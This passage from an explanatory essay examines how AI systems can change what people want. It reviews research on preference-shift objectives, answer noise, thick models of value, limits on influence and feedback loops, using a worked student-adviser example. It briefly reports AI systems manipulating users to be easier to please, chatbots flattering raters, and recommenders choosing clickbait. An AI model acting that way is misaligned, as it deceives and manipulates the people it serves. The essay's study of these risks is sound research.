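The same example could involve visits to the elite college instead of conspiracy theories. The student dislikes the first visit but comes to enjoy them. The numbers could be identical, yet many people would approve of this influence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right objective.

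They compare eight objectives. The table applies each to the student over ten terms, and the adviser can arrange a visit each term. A visit is worth −1 by her present wants and 1 by the wants she acquires after a visit. A term without a visit is worth 0 by either standard and returns her to her present wants.

| Objective | Wants used to score the adviser | Visits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
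| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | 10 | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | 10 | Ignores her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | 0 | Can lock in wants, including adapted ones |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the adviser | 0 | Gives no credit for improving on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those she has at each moment, if the adviser leaves their development unchanged | 0 | Rules out helpful influence such as teaching |
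| Myopic | Those she has now, for the next step only | 0 | Overlooks later harm |
| Privileged | Those that somebody judges to be correct | 0 or 10 | Somebody has to make that judgement |
| ParetoUD | All of them, each of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | 0 | One set of wants can block an act |

With zero visits, a student who gave up on the elite college never sees it, even though that result may look safe.

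Some common training methods resemble objectives in the table. Training a recommender system to maximise engagement over time is close to real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles final reward. This helps explain why chatbots flatter, since an answer that wins the rater over by flattery scores as well as one that earns its rating on merit. Learning someone's preferences once and then serving them for a long time resembles initial reward.

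Serving a person's initial wants does not reliably prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though he is miserable.

Changing how far ahead a system plans does not reliably stop it from influencing what people want. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of problems with two possible sets of wants, that a system maximising real-time reward will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the average reward it can reach. A shorter horizon removes some incentives to influence people but creates others. For example, a system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it loses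 later.

Carroll and colleagues find that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends and children whose wants are changing without a complete theory of how to do it.

### How often people change their answers

An adviser can detect a change in what the student wants only if it has first measured how much her answers vary when her wants stay the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this kind of variation by asking people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient's description listed eight facts, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past drinking.

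Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each over about two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these 404 departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent on choices with many trade-offs.

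Random inconsistency can therefore look like a change in what someone wants. If someone gives her less usual answer 15 percent of the time, at random, two of her answers will differ about 26 percent of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85). An adviser who asks the student about college twice and hears two different answers has little evidence that her wants have changed.

Some of the changes seemed to follow a pattern. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and found that a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to count the change only in the second case, but can't tell the two cases apart from the choices alone.

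Instability also made people harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. The study covered only days and was about invented strangers, so it does not show how much students' own ambitions change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

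### Recording reasons, limiting influence and keeping up to date

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes thick models of value, which record what a value is about and how it fits with a person's other reasons. If a student ranks the local college first, the ranking alone doesn't show whether she wants to be near her sick father or chose it because her friends mocked her ambition. Written principles can be ambiguous, since "be helpful" could mean giving a student the answers to an exam or refusing to, and people who are asked for their values often give political slogans.

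In one existing method, a chatbot interviews people about what they pay attention to when making an important choice. The method keeps the considerations that are part of living well and drops those that are only a means to something else. For the student, it might keep "whether my teachers challenge me" and drop "whether employers know the college's name".

Edelman and colleagues also suggest ways to tell an improvement in someone's values from drift, such as checking whether the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one. If the student stopped caring about demanding teachers only because the elite college seemed closed to her, the change corrected nothing, and the adviser has a reason to raise the subject again. But she may sincerely believe she has become wiser, and then the system has to judge whether she is right.

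Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a related criticism, that the proposal describes what good representations of value should achieve without explaining how to train or control a system that uses them. Their own approach accepts that AI will influence what people want and places five limits on how:

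- The system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- She should not look back on the result with too much regret.
- Her wants should not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as no intervention.
- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

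The limit on influence has a drawback for people whose wants have adapted. In each period, Kanwal and Tran measure how far a person's wants with the system are from her wants under the baseline, and they cap the total over all periods. A lasting change therefore counts again in each period. Suppose good advice leaves the student valuing a degree 2 points more each year than she otherwise would. If the cap is 6, the total reaches it after three years, even if she is delighted with the change.

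Kanwal and Tran recognise that a baseline of no intervention does not work when a person's existing wants reflect discrimination or another structural harm, so somebody has to choose a different baseline. The limit on regret has the same weakness as final reward, because the student looks back with wants that the system has helped to form. The limits on false beliefs and closed options are the most useful for her, because the system can respect them without first deciding whether her want has adapted.

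The values of whole societies change too. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks readers to imagine that researchers had built a powerful AI in 1956, given it the values of the time and used it ever since. To keep an AI's values from becoming outdated, Freedman uses a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, to vote on the system's possible answers. The jurors share a few underlying dimensions of value and differ only in how they weight them, so developers can easily add new jurors and remove old ones.

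If the population's values move by at most δ in each period, and the jury draws equally on the last ω periods, the error from outdated jurors is at most

(ω − 1) · δ / 2

This is 0.2 when δ is 0.1 and there are five periods. A shorter window is more current, but it contains fewer jurors and may represent the population less well.

Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with values set by hand. The fitted jurors ranked 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs the same way the simulated people did. The test shows that the method can recover values of a known form, which is easier than tracking real ones. The shared dimensions also stay fixed, so the jury cannot represent a new concern that falls outside them.

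The method handles adaptation poorly mainly because it ignores why values changed. In the town where closing the college cut support for it from 60 to 30 percent, the updated jury would vote as if people had simply reconsidered and decided against the college.

### One decision under uncertainty

Suppose another student asks the adviser to help her find a job in her home town. The adviser thinks there is a 0.6 probability that this want is settled, in which case the job is worth 6 to her and a degree 3. With a probability of 0.4, she wanted a degree and gave up on it as impossible, in which case the job is worth 4 and the degree 9. Showing her that the degree is open and letting her choose costs 0.5 in time and worry. The average results are

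- help her find the job: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2
- steer her towards the degree: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 5.4
- show her the degree and let her choose: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.7

Steering does slightly better on average than helping with the job, but it makes six students in ten worse off. Showing her the degree does better than either because she knows, or can find out, something the adviser does not. The adviser's estimate of the chance that she gave up on the degree does not have to be accurate, because with these values showing it to her is the best act whenever that chance is between 10 and 83 percent.

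The figure of 6.7 is correct only if a student who gave up on the degree takes it once she learns it is open. Someone whose wants have adapted may decline at first. If she accepts with probability p, showing her the degree yields 4.7 + 2p. This is worse than steering when p is below 0.35, and worse than helping with the job when p is below 0.25. A short message saying the degree is open may therefore not be enough, and a visit or a conversation with students from similar families may be worth the higher cost.

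ParetoUD would forbid even the message. For a student whose want is settled, hearing about the degree leaves her with 5.5 instead of 6, so the message is worse than doing nothing under one possible set of wants. Most people would accept that small loss to one student for a gain of 4.5 to another.

The calculation also depends on an unstated value judgement. If the student who gave up on the degree is only resigned, she still wants it, and the 4 and the 9 describe her present wants. But if she has adapted, she may now value the job at 6 and the degree at 3, as the settled student does. The 4 and the 9 are then what the options would be worth to her if she had never given up. Using them assumes that what she would have wanted in that case should take priority over what she wants now.

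If the adviser counts only present wants, helping with the job yields 6 whichever student she is, and showing her the degree yields at most 5.5. The adviser could instead give some weight to each set of wants. Suppose seeing the degree would revive her old want and she would take it. Showing it to her is then better than helping with the job only if the adviser gives the counterfactual want more than about 53 percent of the weight, assuming that a point means the same on both scales. Better data could improve the estimated probability of 0.4, but more records of her choices would not settle the weight, which is a decision about whose judgement should count.

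### When the system shapes its own evidence

An adviser that serves adjusted wants can also prevent itself from discovering that they have adjusted. Suppose 100 students ask for local jobs. Sixty have settled on these jobs, and 40 gave up on a degree. If the adviser shows them only jobs, all 100 take jobs. If developers then retrain it on these results and assume that the students could have chosen a degree, it will become more confident that students like these prefer jobs and have even less reason to mention degrees to the next hundred.

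Recommender systems already face this problem. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that users can respond only to the items a system recommends, so retraining on their responses makes the data less representative. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next request to a chatbot may partly reflect the chatbot's earlier replies, so a repeated request is weak evidence of an independent preference. Students who know that the adviser learns from them may also distort what they tell it.

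Personalisation could make matters worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalised systems but warns that one which satisfies current preferences too well may leave people so comfortable that they never consider anything else. But personalisation can also help AI agents reflect users' distinctive tastes. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), agents chose between pairs of Facebook pages on behalf of 1,000 users, who had already shown that they liked both pages in each pair. The agents' selections were less distinctive than the users' own preferences. The effect was small, and giving agents a description of the user reduced it by more than half. A system trained on such agents' choices would have slightly less evidence of people's unusual wants.

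Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how a feedback loop can fix a false belief in a whole group. Suppose 100 students and an AI adviser all estimate the chance that someone like them will get into the elite college. The adviser learns from the students' estimates, and the students learn from the adviser's. Each student treats the adviser's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the adviser's trust in each student and λ₂ each student's trust in the adviser, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. The group settles on a false estimate if

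number of students × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 students, trust of just over 0.1 on each side is enough for the loop to increase the group's confidence faster than new observations can correct it, so more evidence does not correct the group's beliefs. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee this result. Fact-checking and other independent sources of knowledge also counteract it.

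Qiu and colleagues found that in real ChatGPT conversations, the variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after some new versions came out and stayed lower. In other cases, it rose over time. This is suggestive evidence of a feedback loop, but it concerns what people write about, which is only indirect evidence of what they want out of life.

Developers can weaken the loop by sometimes offering options that the system does not expect people to choose. Suppose the adviser tells ten of the 100 students, picked at random, that a degree is open to them. If those who had given up on a degree accept, about four of the ten will accept, and there is only a 0.4 percent chance that none will. The ten students lose 5 points in total from the test, and the four gain 20, measured by what they wanted before they gave up on a degree.

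The test is much weaker if adapted students usually decline at first. If only a quarter of the 40 would accept, the adviser can expect one acceptance among the ten, and there is a 33 percent chance that none of the ten will accept. The adviser's developers might then conclude that all the students had wanted local jobs from the start. To avoid that mistake, they would have to keep the offer open and ask the same students again after giving them time to take it seriously.
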